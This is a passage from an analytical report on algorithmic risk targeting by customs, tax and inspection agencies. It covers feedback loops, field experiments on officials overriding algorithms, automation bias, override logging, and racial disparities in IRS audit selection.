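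The total number of false declarations distinguishes deterrence from displacement, and customs can estimate it with random inspections. With deterrence, the share of released declarations that are false stays at 1.05%, and with displacement it rises to 1.47%. To detect that rise reliably, customs would need more than 5,000 random inspections in each period, or over a hundred rounds of 50. A small authority might have to settle for a rough answer after several years.

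Targets for clearance times create a different loop, one with reinforcing feedback. A manager who has to release goods faster will be tempted to inspect fewer of them, starting with the random inspections, which rarely find anything. Fewer inspections produce fewer labels, and the model gradually becomes worse at telling honest traders from dishonest ones. Officers then open more honest shipments for every fraud they find, traders complain about the delays, and the pressure to cut inspections grows.

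The early results of cutting inspections are misleading. If customs inspected only the 50 declarations the model ranked highest, instead of the top 500, goods would clear faster and the hit rate would rise, even though more fraud got through. Customs would also lose nine tenths of the new labels. It might take months before the model visibly deteriorated, and by then the managers who made the cut might have moved on.

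Customs should keep its clearance targets, because delays cost honest traders money and reducing delays is one of the best reasons to use a model. It could leave random inspections out of the clearance figures so that managers gain nothing by cutting inspections. It would still have to keep those inspections short, because traders would wait just as long whether or not the figures included them.

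Measuring success in recovered duty can draw effort away from safety. Suppose one container has a 30% chance of hiding $2,000 in unpaid duty. Another has a 30% chance of holding phone chargers that catch fire, but the importer has paid the duty in full. A model that ranks containers by expected duty values the first at $600 and the second at zero. Officers open the first container, and the result helps the model find more cases like it. Any duty recovered also gives managers a reason to spend more inspection hours on containers the model selects. Nobody opens the second container, so it produces no revenue and no inspection result for the model to learn from.

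Recovered duty is still a useful measure because it is easy to compare across ports and many governments depend on the money, but using it alone causes problems. McMinn makes the related point that counts of inspections, licences and prosecutions measure an agency's activity but not the harm it has prevented.

Customs could put a dollar value on safety. If it valued finding dangerous chargers at $10,000, the container suspected of holding them would have an expected value of $3,000 and go to the top of the list. But someone has to choose that figure, and the choice decides whose interests come first. Van der Heijden raises this as an ethical problem for systems analysis in general, because giving more weight to some views of a problem gives more power to the people who hold them. Reserving a fixed share of inspections for safety is cruder, but outsiders can see and debate it more easily.

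Errors in one agency's data can also spread to another's. Suppose two importers each file 400 declarations a year, and 2% of each importer's declarations are false. A food agency wrongly lists one of them as a repeat offender. The customs model uses the food agency's data, so it selects half of that importer's declarations for inspection, compared with 5% of the other's. Officers then find about four false declarations a year from the listed importer and 0.4 on average from the other, which means none in most years. Customs sends these counts to the food agency, where they appear to confirm the original entry.

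The importer now has a bad record at two agencies, though it is as honest as its competitor. Correcting the food agency's list would not be enough, because the extra inspections have left genuine breaches on the customs record. The agencies also need to share the number of inspections, because four breaches in 200 inspections is a rate of 2%, the same as 0.4 in 20. A check of the model's accuracy could miss this problem and even count the four breaches as successes.

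Each loop needs an indicator and someone who is responsible for acting on it. The table gives one possible allocation.

| Loop | Indicator | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Traders adapt to targeting | Estimated total of false declarations, including those missed | The head of targeting |
| Clearance targets reduce labels | New labels per month, and the share of planned random inspections that officers carry out | The executive who sets the clearance target |
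| Recovered duty displaces safety | Safety inspections per month, and the rate of unsafe goods in random inspections | The product safety regulator, with an agreed share of inspections |
| Errors spread between agencies | Days until a correction reaches every agency that uses the record | The agency that created the record |

Each loop has one owner, who can change what drives it. The data team could measure all of these indicators, but it cannot relax a clearance target or correct another agency's register. Errors between agencies are the hardest to assign, because each agency has reason to treat them as somebody else's problem. A written agreement could at least name the agency responsible. When many people are partly at fault, having one owner also makes it harder to use the system's complexity as an excuse for doing nothing, a danger that van der Heijden describes.

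The loops can also affect one another. If customs cuts random inspections to meet a clearance target, it loses its best means of telling deterrence from displacement. Each decision may look sensible to the manager who makes it, so someone more senior has to review the indicators together.

Ordinary accuracy checks are still necessary. They are cheaper than a study of the whole system, and they can catch coding mistakes, bad data and the effects of drift. Van der Heijden sees room for both approaches. Steel and Mumford (2026), looking back on their careers in regulation, likewise conclude that managing regulation well takes a combination of practices rather than a single instrument.

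### How well the approach has worked

There is little evidence that systems thinking improves regulation. For his 2020 review, van der Heijden searched 15 leading journals and found 637 articles that used its vocabulary. Only 59 of these were mainly about regulation, and only nine seriously applied ideas from the systems literature. As a check, he read a random quarter of the 637 in full and found three such articles, all already among the nine. Such articles are therefore probably rare in those journals, though he notes that specialised modelling journals contain some further work.

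Seven of the nine articles draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law, politics and the economy as separate systems, each with its own logic. These articles help explain why firms might obey the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. In another, Karen Yeung sorts algorithmic regulation into eight forms according to whether its standards are fixed or adaptive, whether it detects breaches afterwards or tries to predict them, and whether it acts automatically or advises a person. A customs model that ranks shipments for officers is predictive and advisory, while one that clears low-risk goods by itself is predictive and automatic. Yeung's classification is useful for deciding who has to monitor what, but she did not measure whether any of the forms improves regulation.

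The remaining article comes closest to a practical test. It simulates a New York law on HIV testing under different assumptions about how the law would be carried out. The initial surge in diagnoses varied, but the long-run pattern was much the same. The simulation also showed which indicators best reflected the law's performance. A customs authority could use a similar simulation to compare the indicators in the table before paying to collect them, though the results would depend heavily on its guess about how traders respond.

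Later work has not closed the gap. Van der Heijden (2022), in *The Value of Systems Thinking for and in Regulatory Governance*, started from 757 articles to weigh the pros and cons of the approach and set out an agenda for the missing research. Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of systems thinking in public policy*, say the extent of its use inside government is unclear. The thesis *An Evaluation of How Systems Thinking Can Improve Regulation* applies five systems methods, including causal loop diagrams, to New Zealand's drinking water rules. Because this was a desk exercise, it can show whether a diagram helps an analyst understand a problem but not whether the water becomes safer.

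Stewardship has a longer record in practice. After eight years of the duty, van der Heijden found in 2021 that agencies had not managed to put it into practice in a coherent and consistent way. He gave four reasons:

- The duty sets a broad goal, but agencies wanted to know the minimum they had to do.
- Agencies could not tell where a regulatory system begins and ends. The system might be all transport, road transport, vehicle safety or just the certification of vehicle inspectors.
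- They made little progress in working together, even where they shared a system.
- They did not agree on what stewardship means.

He bases his judgement mainly on his own work with the agencies, so it is a more reliable guide to the kinds of difficulty they had than to how common each one was.

Kudrna is more favourable and has more data. He reviewed nine agencies' publications and found descriptions of about 116 regulatory systems, roughly 60% of an estimated 200. The practice had survived several changes of government and was becoming better established. But his test was lenient, since anything beyond a list of keywords counted as evidence of stewardship. The boundary problem also remained, with the Ministry of Justice counting 52 systems and the Ministry of Transport only one. Cooperation between agencies and interest from ministers were the weakest points.

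Kudrna's strongest evidence concerns a new type of bill that lets a department update many laws at once if nearly all parties in Parliament agree. Thirteen such bills appeared between 2016 and 2024, containing 1,155 changes by his counts. One bill fell because the minister missed its first reading. Kudrna calculates that the bills at least doubled the rate at which Parliament adapted legislation. He compares this with a Parliament that had only an older kind of tidying-up bill, so the calculation leaves out changes that ordinary Acts might have made anyway. Most of the bills' changes were small, and only 48 were significant enough to require an impact assessment, although the proportion rose from 2% to 6%.

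Kudrna's results and van der Heijden's are compatible, because departments can get better at repairing their own laws while failing to work together on shared systems. Neither result shows that people are safer or that firms find it easier to comply, since Kudrna counted documents and amendments rather than measuring effects. The New Zealand Customs Service is not among the nine agencies he examined. His findings also concern legislation, which changes only when Parliament acts, whereas a targeting model may change every week. The claim that stewardship would improve the oversight of AI is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

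A customs authority could test part of it directly by leaving random inspections out of the clearance target at half of its ports, chosen by lot, and keeping the old target at the others. After a year or two, it could compare how many labels each group produced and how well the models trained on them performed. Unlike a replay of old records, this test would include the reactions of real traders. Some might send their goods through the other ports, so the authority would also have to watch for shifts in traffic.

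## Experiments: officials and algorithms choosing whom to inspect

The replays of old customs records assumed that officers inspect whatever a model selects. In practice, officers may skip some of its selections, search them carelessly or take a bribe to let them through. Field experiments capture this behaviour because real officials decide what to do with the recommendations. Their results differ widely. Tax inspectors in Senegal chose better than a scoring formula, while restaurant inspectors in Boston skipped most of an algorithm's suggestions and probably did worse as a result.

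### Tax inspectors and a scoring formula

Until 2018, inspectors in Senegal chose at their own discretion which firms to audit. According to *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas 2018), discretion lets inspectors use their informal knowledge of a firm, but it leaves room for misjudgement, bias and corruption. From 2018, the tax administration used a formula to choose about half of the audits in participating tax centres.

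The formula described in *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) combines each firm's tax returns with records from customs, government purchasing and trading partners to find two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy is a mismatch between sources, such as a firm reporting less turnover than its customs records imply. An anomaly is a figure that is unusual compared with those of similar firms, such as a very low profit margin. The formula scores each sign by its severity, gives discrepancies more weight and adds up the scores from the last four years.

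The researchers set the weights by judgement because the administration had too few digitised audit results to train a model. The formula is therefore a set of written rules, not predictive AI. In an early test, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted past evasion about as accurately but was harder to interpret.

Each year inspectors first listed the firms they wanted to audit. The researchers then added the firms with the highest scores, usually as many as the inspectors had listed. They also randomly selected 10% to 20% of the desk audits, which a single inspector carries out from the office. The 2019 programme covered 1,298 firms in seven tax centres. The experiment compares the firms each method preferred; it did not randomly assign firms to the two methods.

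*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits selected by the formula were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those on the inspectors' list and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues gave the shortfall in detected evasion as 89%. In a World Bank review that shares the paper's title, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code on the original data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. Their check covers the calculations and cannot show whether another country would get the same result.

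The 47% reflects how inspectors handled the cases as well as how good the selections were. Inspectors knew which cases were not their own and could give them less effort, and they never opened some of them. Suppose inspectors complete 60 of 100 audits from their own list and 43 of 100 from the formula's. Even if every completed audit finds the same amount, the formula's list yields 28% less.

Still, the inspectors probably knew something the formula did not take into account. In the 2022 analysis, which used partial results, they chose firms with 53% more declared turnover on average, and large firms can owe more tax. The formula treated low declared turnover as a warning sign, so it tended to select smaller firms. It was more likely than the inspectors to pick evaders among firms with outside records, such as customs data, but less likely among the rest. Only about 28% of taxpayers had such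 records. According to the 2025 paper, even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so better software alone would not have closed the gap.

### Restaurant inspectors with the final say

Inspectors in a large US city had to visit every restaurant in their area at least twice a year but reached only about 40% of them. In early 2016 the city tested whether algorithms could help them choose which restaurants to inspect. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) analyses the trial. An earlier version of the paper, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019), identifies the city as Boston.

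The city combined three rankings:

- Inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them.
- A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations.
- A random forest used past violations along with ratings, prices and other data from the review site Yelp.

Each inspector received one list that mixed the top choices from all three in random order. Inspectors knew that the city's data team had added restaurants, but not that algorithms had chosen them. The city asked inspectors to work down the list but let them make the final choice.

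The lists held 1,042 restaurants, and inspectors visited 361 of them. The researchers gave each violation one, two or five points according to its severity. Among the visited restaurants, those that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. Those picked by either algorithm averaged about five points more, equal to one extra serious violation such as poor refrigeration. The simple average did about as well as the random forest, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about four points in either direction.

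Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly (about 170 visits), but only 27% to 29% of those that only one of the algorithms had ranked highly (about 57 visits). If they had first visited all 205 of the algorithms' picks and then 22 of their own, they would have found roughly 40% more violation points in the same number of visits. This assumes that the restaurants they skipped were as bad as the ones they visited.

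The inspectors said they had tried to save travel time, but a restaurant on an algorithm's list was often closer than the one they went to next. Their choices did not clearly favour overdue inspections or more serious violations either. In the published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) conclude that inspectors overrode the suggestions partly to serve other aims, but did not achieve better outcomes overall. Inspectors seem to have relied on rules of thumb. They suspected older restaurants, for example, and their own picks had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the two algorithms' picks.

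This conclusion is weakened by the problem of selective labels, since nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were. Inspectors may have visited the suggested restaurants they had reason to suspect. If the 148 algorithm picks they skipped averaged 4.9 points or less, the algorithms' full lists averaged no more than the 6.8 points of the inspectors' own picks. The researchers found no sign that inspectors had favoured the algorithms' higher-ranked suggestions, but inspectors could have used knowledge that the rankings did not contain. Inspecting a random sample of the skipped restaurants would have settled the question.

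Low use also occurred outside Boston. In another US department that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed, 39% of 36 inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations. The published study covers interviews with 55 departments, which all gave inspectors considerable authority over whom to visit.

### Officials and algorithms valuing property

A second trial with Senegal's tax administration had the opposite result to the audit experiment. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, studied how officials value property for tax in the capital, Dakar. This task differs from choosing whom to inspect but resembles the customs task of checking a declared price.

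The trial ran from June 2021 to April 2023 and covered 94 neighbourhoods with more than 41,600 properties. In 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, officials valued properties by their own judgement. In the other 47, an algorithm predicted values from satellite images and from features that officials recorded on site. The researchers then applied a second algorithm to the same neighbourhoods, using only location and built area. To measure errors, they had certified assessors value 2,289 properties independently. This avoided selective labels, because the assessors' values did not depend on what the officials or the algorithms had decided.

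Compared with officials' judgement, the first algorithm reduced the average error by 45% and the second by 56%. The second did better, despite fitting the calibration data less well, because officials sometimes entered the wrong features into the first. Staff can therefore make an algorithm less accurate by entering wrong data, even if nobody overrides its result.

Officials undervalued expensive properties most. Owners in the top fifth by value faced an effective tax rate of 1.7%, when the tax code implied 8.6%. To test whether corruption explained this, the researchers showed officials photographs of properties in an exercise where they had nothing to gain. The officials made the same mistake, which suggests they lacked knowledge. They also valued a property 31% lower when the description said its owner was retired.

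However, officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties. The gap between the two also narrowed where officials had met the owner or the property was rented. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that if the government wants to protect owners of cheap homes from overvaluation, it could leave the cheapest fifth of properties to officials and use the second algorithm for the rest.

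The comparison may favour the algorithms somewhat, because they learned from 4,916 values supplied by the same kind of assessors who set the benchmark. The algorithms became less accurate when the researchers recalibrated them with values from surveys, but they still did better than officials.

The available data probably explain much of the difference between the two Senegalese trials. The property algorithms could learn from thousands of professional valuations, while the audit formula had hand-set weights and little evidence of past evasion. The officials differed too. Knebelmann and colleagues describe the audit inspectors as highly skilled, whereas the field officials in Dakar had less training than the assessors.

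### Giving customs inspectors the reasons

A customs inspector who sees only a high risk score does not know what to look for. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more information helps. Between October 2018 and February 2019, Madagascar's customs service randomly selected two groups of high-risk import declarations. For one group, risk management staff wrote detailed comments on the goods' value. For the other, they added a tag telling the inspector that someone would later check how the declaration was handled.

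The detailed comments raised the share of declarations in which inspectors reported fraud by 3.1 percentage points and the tax yield by one point. These figures exclude declarations that already had a valuation report from GasyNet, a public-private partnership that helps customs with risk analysis. Only comments with specific facts, such as prices or earlier transactions, improved the results. The comments cost little because the unit hired no extra staff, but they slowed clearance.

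Inspectors made smaller tax adjustments when more than $10,000 in tax was at stake, which is when importers have the most reason to offer a bribe. The tags led inspectors to scan more shipments, but the inspectors found no more fraud and collected no more tax. In a survey before the trial, only 6% of inspectors thought that the service punished unethical behaviour appropriately, so the threat of being checked may have done little to deter them. The trial also followed a period of strikes and overlapped with a presidential election, when inspectors may have expected their leaders to change. Non-experimental work also points to corruption. *Corruption in Customs* found that people had manipulated which inspectors received which declarations at the main port.

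The GasyNet reports seem to have had a much larger effect, raising fraud findings by 21.7 percentage points and tax collection by 5.2. But the service did not assign these reports at random, so the researchers compared ports and periods in which declarations with the same risk score had different chances of getting a report. Their estimate is valid only if those differences affected inspectors only through the reports. The researchers checked several other explanations, including inspectors' workload, but the estimate is still less reliable than the result for the comments.

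In Senegal, extra information had less effect. For randomly chosen desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors either a readable file of the firm's data or its three main risk indicators. In the 2022 analysis, inspectors became more likely to start these audits but did not find significantly more evasion. One likely reason is that a desk auditor with a list of risk indicators still has most of the investigation to do, whereas a comment with a reference price gives a customs inspector something specific to check against the declaration.

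### When an override adds information

An override improves the selection if the official knows something relevant that is missing from the data. Tax inspectors in Senegal did better than the formula among firms with few outside records. In Dakar, officials could learn things from owners that satellite images do not show.

The Boston inspectors' suspicion of older restaurants, by contrast, was a general belief that past inspection records can test. The agency can add a restaurant's age to the algorithm if the belief is true, but if it is false, each inspector who acts on it loses part of the algorithm's benefit. Customs could use the same distinction. An officer who notices a damaged seal should be free to open the container at once, while one who suspects a whole country's exports should pass the idea to the data team for testing.

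In Madagascar, however, an official may know better than the tool and still make a worse decision on purpose. The ability to override the tool is most useful to a corrupt inspector when a shipment is worth a lot. An authority could require a second officer's signature to release any shipment above a certain value that the tool scores as high-risk. This would delay some honest importers of expensive goods, and it would not help if both officers took bribes.

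### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias leads officials to make the opposite mistake and follow bad advice. None of these four trials measured it, because none gave officials advice known to be wrong and recorded how many followed it. The low uptake in Boston and Senegal does not rule it out, because an officer may ignore a tool that creates extra work but readily accept one that allows a quick release.

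Measuring automation bias requires cases with known answers and a comparison group that receives no advice, since officials also make mistakes on their own:

automation bias = P(wrong decision | wrong advice) − P(wrong decision | no advice)

Suppose a customs authority gives two groups of officers the same 100 old declarations and already knows the true status of each. One group works unaided, while the other sees the AI tool's advice, which is right for 80 declarations and wrong for 20.

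| | Errors without advice | Errors with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 declarations with wrong advice | 3 (15%) | 8 (40%) |
| 80 declarations with right advice | 12 (15%) | 4 (5%) |
| All 100 | 15 | 12 |

Here automation bias is 25 percentage points, yet officers make fewer mistakes with the tool than without it. The agency would do better to reduce the bias than to withdraw the tool, unless the five errors it causes are much more harmful than the eight it prevents, as they could be if they let dangerous goods through.

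Officers who know they are taking a test may be unusually careful, so customs should also check live work. In the Senegalese trial, random desk audits and those chosen by the formula were both labelled "New methods" in the inspectors' files. Customs could likewise add randomly chosen shipments to the list of flagged ones without telling officers which are which. If officers reported breaches equally often in both groups, either the scores are no better than random selection or officers are accepting the flags without proper checks. To find out which, a second officer who had not seen the first result could re-examine some shipments. Customs should do this second check before it penalises any importer in the random group.

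A second examination would also help interpret results like those from Madagascar, where researchers used inspectors' own reports to measure fraud detection. If an inspector copied a reference price from a comment without checking the goods, the report would count as a success even if the comment was wrong. Chalendard and colleagues consider the reports a good guide to actual fraud because evasion is common in Madagascar. The risk of false reports would be greater in a country where most importers are honest.

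Two features of these trials might reduce automation bias, but no group tested them for that purpose. Boston's inspectors ranked restaurants before they saw the algorithms' choices. A customs officer could record a first judgement before seeing the score, at least for a sample of cases, since doing so every time would slow clearance. In Madagascar, the useful comments contained facts that an inspector could verify. An officer who reads that similar lamps cost twice as much last month can look up those imports, but cannot check a bare score of 87.

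### Logging and testing overrides

A count of overrides does not show whether they help. In the running example, the model flags 500 of 10,000 declarations, of which 100 are false. Suppose officers skip 100 of the flagged declarations and inspect 100 others of their own choice. The table compares officers who skip flags without useful knowledge to officers who can tell which flags are mistaken.

| | Skips without useful knowledge | Skips with useful knowledge |
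|---|---|---|
| Overrides in the log | 100 | 100 |
| False declarations among those skipped | 20 | 5 |
| Found among the 400 flagged and inspected | 80 | 95 |
| Found among the officers' own 100 choices | 15 | 15 |
| Total found | 95 | 110 |

If officers had followed the model throughout, they would have found 100. The overrides therefore lose five finds in one case and gain ten in the other. The number of overrides and the hit rate of the officers' own choices are the same in both cases, so a manager who looked only at those choices could not tell whether overriding the model had increased or reduced the number of finds.

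To tell the two cases apart, customs has to inspect some of the skipped declarations. If it picked 40 of the 100 at random, it would expect to find eight false ones in the first case and two in the second. If it took five or more false declarations as a sign of bad overrides, it would be right more than nine times in ten. Someone other than the officer who skipped the declaration should inspect the goods, which have to stay under customs control until the random selection is made.

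Inspecting skipped declarations costs little compared with randomly sampling all released goods, because skipped declarations have high scores and contain more fraud. But it cannot replace the random sample, because it leaves out goods with low scores.

A useful log would record the score and reasons the officer saw, the officer's decision and reason, and the result of any inspection. It should also show when officers did not act. In Senegal, inspectors mostly resisted by never starting some audits, not by recording objections. The researchers had also put each inspector's cases in a random order but could not make inspectors follow it. A log of formal overrides would not have shown either problem. Customs should therefore compare how often, and how quickly, officers complete inspections from each source.

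If officers know whether they or the tool chose a case, they may search their own choices more thoroughly, which makes the tool look worse than it is. Boston reduced this problem by using mixed lists that did not mark which restaurants the algorithms had chosen. Customs could hide the source of cases during a trial but should not do so permanently, because officers need to see a tool's reasons to challenge them.

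If managers use the log to punish every override that turns out badly, officers will follow the tool to protect themselves, and the agency will lose the benefit of their knowledge. It is fairer to group overrides by the reason officers gave and judge each group as a whole. If officers who cite a certain reason are usually right, the data team can add it to the model, and if they are usually wrong, a supervisor can show them the results.

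### From audits and restaurants to imports

Like these agencies, customs authorities have too many cases, and their inspectors decide how much effort to give each one. The finding most likely to apply to customs is that a good prediction has little value if officials do not act on it. This finding appeared in tax and food safety, in a rich country and a poor one.

The relative skill of officials and algorithms is less likely to carry over. A full tax audit in Senegal can last months, and inspectors often specialise in a sector or area, so they can get to know firms. A customs officer may have only minutes for a declaration from an unfamiliar importer. Large customs services also have far more past cases to train a model on than Senegal's tax administration had. Both differences favour the algorithm, except on new routes and products, where it has no past cases.

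Customs also can't assume that a simple average will do as well as a complex model. A restaurant builds up a record at one address, but a dishonest importer can leave a bad record behind by starting a new company. In the Nigerian replay, choosing the importers with the worst records found far less fraud than DATE did.

Corruption may be the most important difference between Boston and Madagascar. The Boston researchers thought it was unlikely to explain the overrides because inspectors changed areas every two years. In Madagascar, customs inspectors earned about $11,000 a year, and each inspector at the main port oversaw more than $30 million in revenue. A World Bank article on the country's reforms concludes that getting incentives right is crucial.

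All these experiments measured what an inspection found or how accurate a valuation was, but an inspection may also change later behaviour. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) use years in which Pakistan's tax authority chose income tax audits entirely at random to estimate an audit's immediate revenue, effect on later tax payments and cost. A customs model that ranked importers by all three might select different importers from one that ranked them by expected duty.

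A more direct test for customs is under way in Paraguay. IGC's *Countering customs fraud and corruption with machine learning* describes a randomised trial of an algorithm that predicts import tax evasion. The project is scheduled to run from February 2025 to September 2026. The IGC, a research centre based at the London School of Economics, says the algorithm significantly improves accuracy and reduces delays, but its project page gives no figures from the trial.

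## Studies of targeting in operation

An agency's own records cover far more inspections than any experiment, and they show officials doing their ordinary work. But officials or software chose most of those inspections for a reason. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the records alone what inspectors would have found elsewhere, whether another way of choosing would have worked better, or whether an inspection changed what a firm did afterwards. The most informative studies use some part of the work that the agency left to chance.

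### Who gets a tax audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so its software cannot use race to select audits. Yet Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. Two of the eight researchers worked for the IRS and the Treasury.

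The researchers first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood:

P(Black | names, area) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(area | Black)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability is this product divided by the sum of it and the matching product for non-Black people. The formula assumes that names and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often untrue, but using area alone gave similar results.

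A probability is not a known race, so they calculated the gap in two ways, one likely to be too low and the other too high. Suppose 10,000 taxpayers live in each of two areas, and 80% of those in the first area and 20% of those in the second are Black. In the first area the IRS audits 3.6% of Black taxpayers and 1.6% of the others, which makes 320 audits. In the second it audits 3% and 1%, or 140. The true gap across both areas is 2.36 percentage points. A researcher who knows only the totals for each area can estimate it as follows:

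- **Weighting.** Count each audit in the first area as 80% Black and each one in the second as 20% Black. This gives audit rates of 2.84% and 1.76%, a gap of 1.08 points. It is too low because it assumes that the IRS treats everyone within an area alike.
- **A straight line.** The audit rate rises by 1.8 points (from 1.4% to 3.2%) as the Black share rises by 60 points, so going from 0% to 100% Black would add 3 points. This is too high because it attributes the whole difference between the areas to race.

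The true gap lies between the two estimates if both errors run in these directions. To check that they do, the researchers matched 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that list race. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan and Fisher, 2023) also warns that predictions from names and addresses generally understate racial gaps.

The two national estimates of the gap were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, when the IRS audited only about 0.5% of all returns. The results were similar for four other tax years.

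### How the prediction target produced the gap

The gap was largest among people who claimed the earned income tax credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers based on their income and the children living with them. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. A program called the Dependent Database selected about three quarters of the audited claims without human review.

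Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often, so differences in underreporting do not explain the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues therefore examined what the software was designed to detect. According to public documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who claim refundable credits, such as the EITC, without being eligible, rather than to find all unpaid tax.

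The researchers used nearly 72,000 random IRS audits to test whether the choice of what to predict mattered. They trained one model to predict all underreported tax and another to predict only overclaimed credits. They also simulated perfect knowledge of each amount, to separate the effect of the target from the effect of prediction errors. Every simulated method audited 1.45% of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claimants, the same share as the IRS.

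| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Model predicting overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Model predicting all underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Perfect knowledge of all underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

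Changing the target reversed the gap. A third of the returns the model picked for overclaimed credits wrongly claimed a child or other dependent, compared with 4% of those it picked for all underreported tax. The researchers estimate that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of other claimants made this error. They suggest that differences in marriage rates contribute, because the rules can prevent someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

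The largest sums of unpaid tax come from a different group, people with substantial business income who report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. This group is disproportionately non-Black. A model that predicts all unpaid tax ranks these people first because hidden income has no upper limit, while a credit has a maximum value ($6,143 for the EITC in 2014).

Prediction errors also played a part. If the IRS knew exactly which credits were overclaimed, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.75 for the model and 1.96 in practice. The errors may arise partly because the birth records the IRS uses to check claims more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers. Better data could narrow the gap, but more than half of it would remain as long as the software was used only to find overclaimed credits.

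If the target changed, returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of the audits. The IRS spent about $370 on auditing each of these returns and $23 on each other EITC return, so the average audit would cost roughly ten times as much. The extra tax found would still far exceed the extra cost, although this estimate uses the amounts auditors proposed, before accounting for appeals and unpaid debts. With the same staff, the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants.

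A customs authority must decide whether a model should predict wrong tariff codes or unpaid duty. Small firms without a customs specialist may make many mistakes in tariff codes that each lose little duty, while a few large importers with false invoices may account for most of the lost duty. The authority should compare which importers each target would select before it trains a model.

### What the IRS changed

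The IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee in a letter that internal work had confirmed the general findings. It promised far fewer postal audits of refundable credits and had already changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also planned to pilot two other ways of selecting EITC cases.

*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, found that the division handling most EITC audits opened 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The division also introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and prepared two machine-learning pilots. One would compete with the Dependent Database. The other looks for false business expenses and tests whether auditing larger businesses would narrow the racial gap.

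Cutting audits reduces the burden on claimants, but not necessarily the racial inequality. If the 53% cut fell evenly on all claimants, the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants would shrink from 1.96 to 0.92 percentage points, but the IRS would still audit Black claimants 2.9 times as often. The overall gap between Black and other taxpayers would also narrow, because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* cites a preliminary IRS analysis estimating that auditing claimants and non-claimants at the same rate would narrow the overall gap as much as auditing Black and non-Black claimants at the same rate.

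TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. Without a goal set in advance, managers could present almost any reduction as a success. The IRS planned to estimate the race of audited taxpayers once most of the audits had closed, but had not decided how it would use the result. It agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

The labels were also a problem, because the IRS counts an audit as having found an error if the taxpayer never answers its letters, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Suppose 100 audits confirm 50 errors, clear 20 people and get no reply from 30. The IRS would report a hit rate of 80%, but the rate among people who replied would be 71%. In practice, 25% to 36% of Dependent Database audits closed without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, and IRS research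 found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond.

The IRS uses past results to plan new audits, so it may be more likely to audit the kinds of return whose filers tend not to respond. IRS officials told GAO that past research had not suggested that many filers who did not respond were eligible for the credit, but accepted that some probably were. Customs authorities could avoid the same doubt by labelling unanswered price queries separately.

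### Inspections that prevent injuries

A tax audit mainly recovers money, whereas a safety inspection is useful if it prevents harm, so the most dangerous workplace is not always the best one to inspect. Suppose that over five years a foundry would have 40 serious injuries, two of which an inspection would prevent, while a warehouse would have 25, four of which an inspection would prevent. A model that predicts injuries would rank the foundry first, but inspecting the warehouse would prevent more of them.

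A workplace's risk is the number of injuries expected there without an inspection. The benefit of inspecting it is how much an inspection is expected to reduce that number. Nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection over the same period. Comparing injuries before and after an inspection is misleading if the agency picks workplaces that have just had a bad year, because some of them were merely unlucky and would have improved anyway.

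A US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme targeted dangerous workplaces but assigned some inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this random assignment in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* to compare similar workplaces with and without an inspection. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, 9% below the roughly 27 expected without one.

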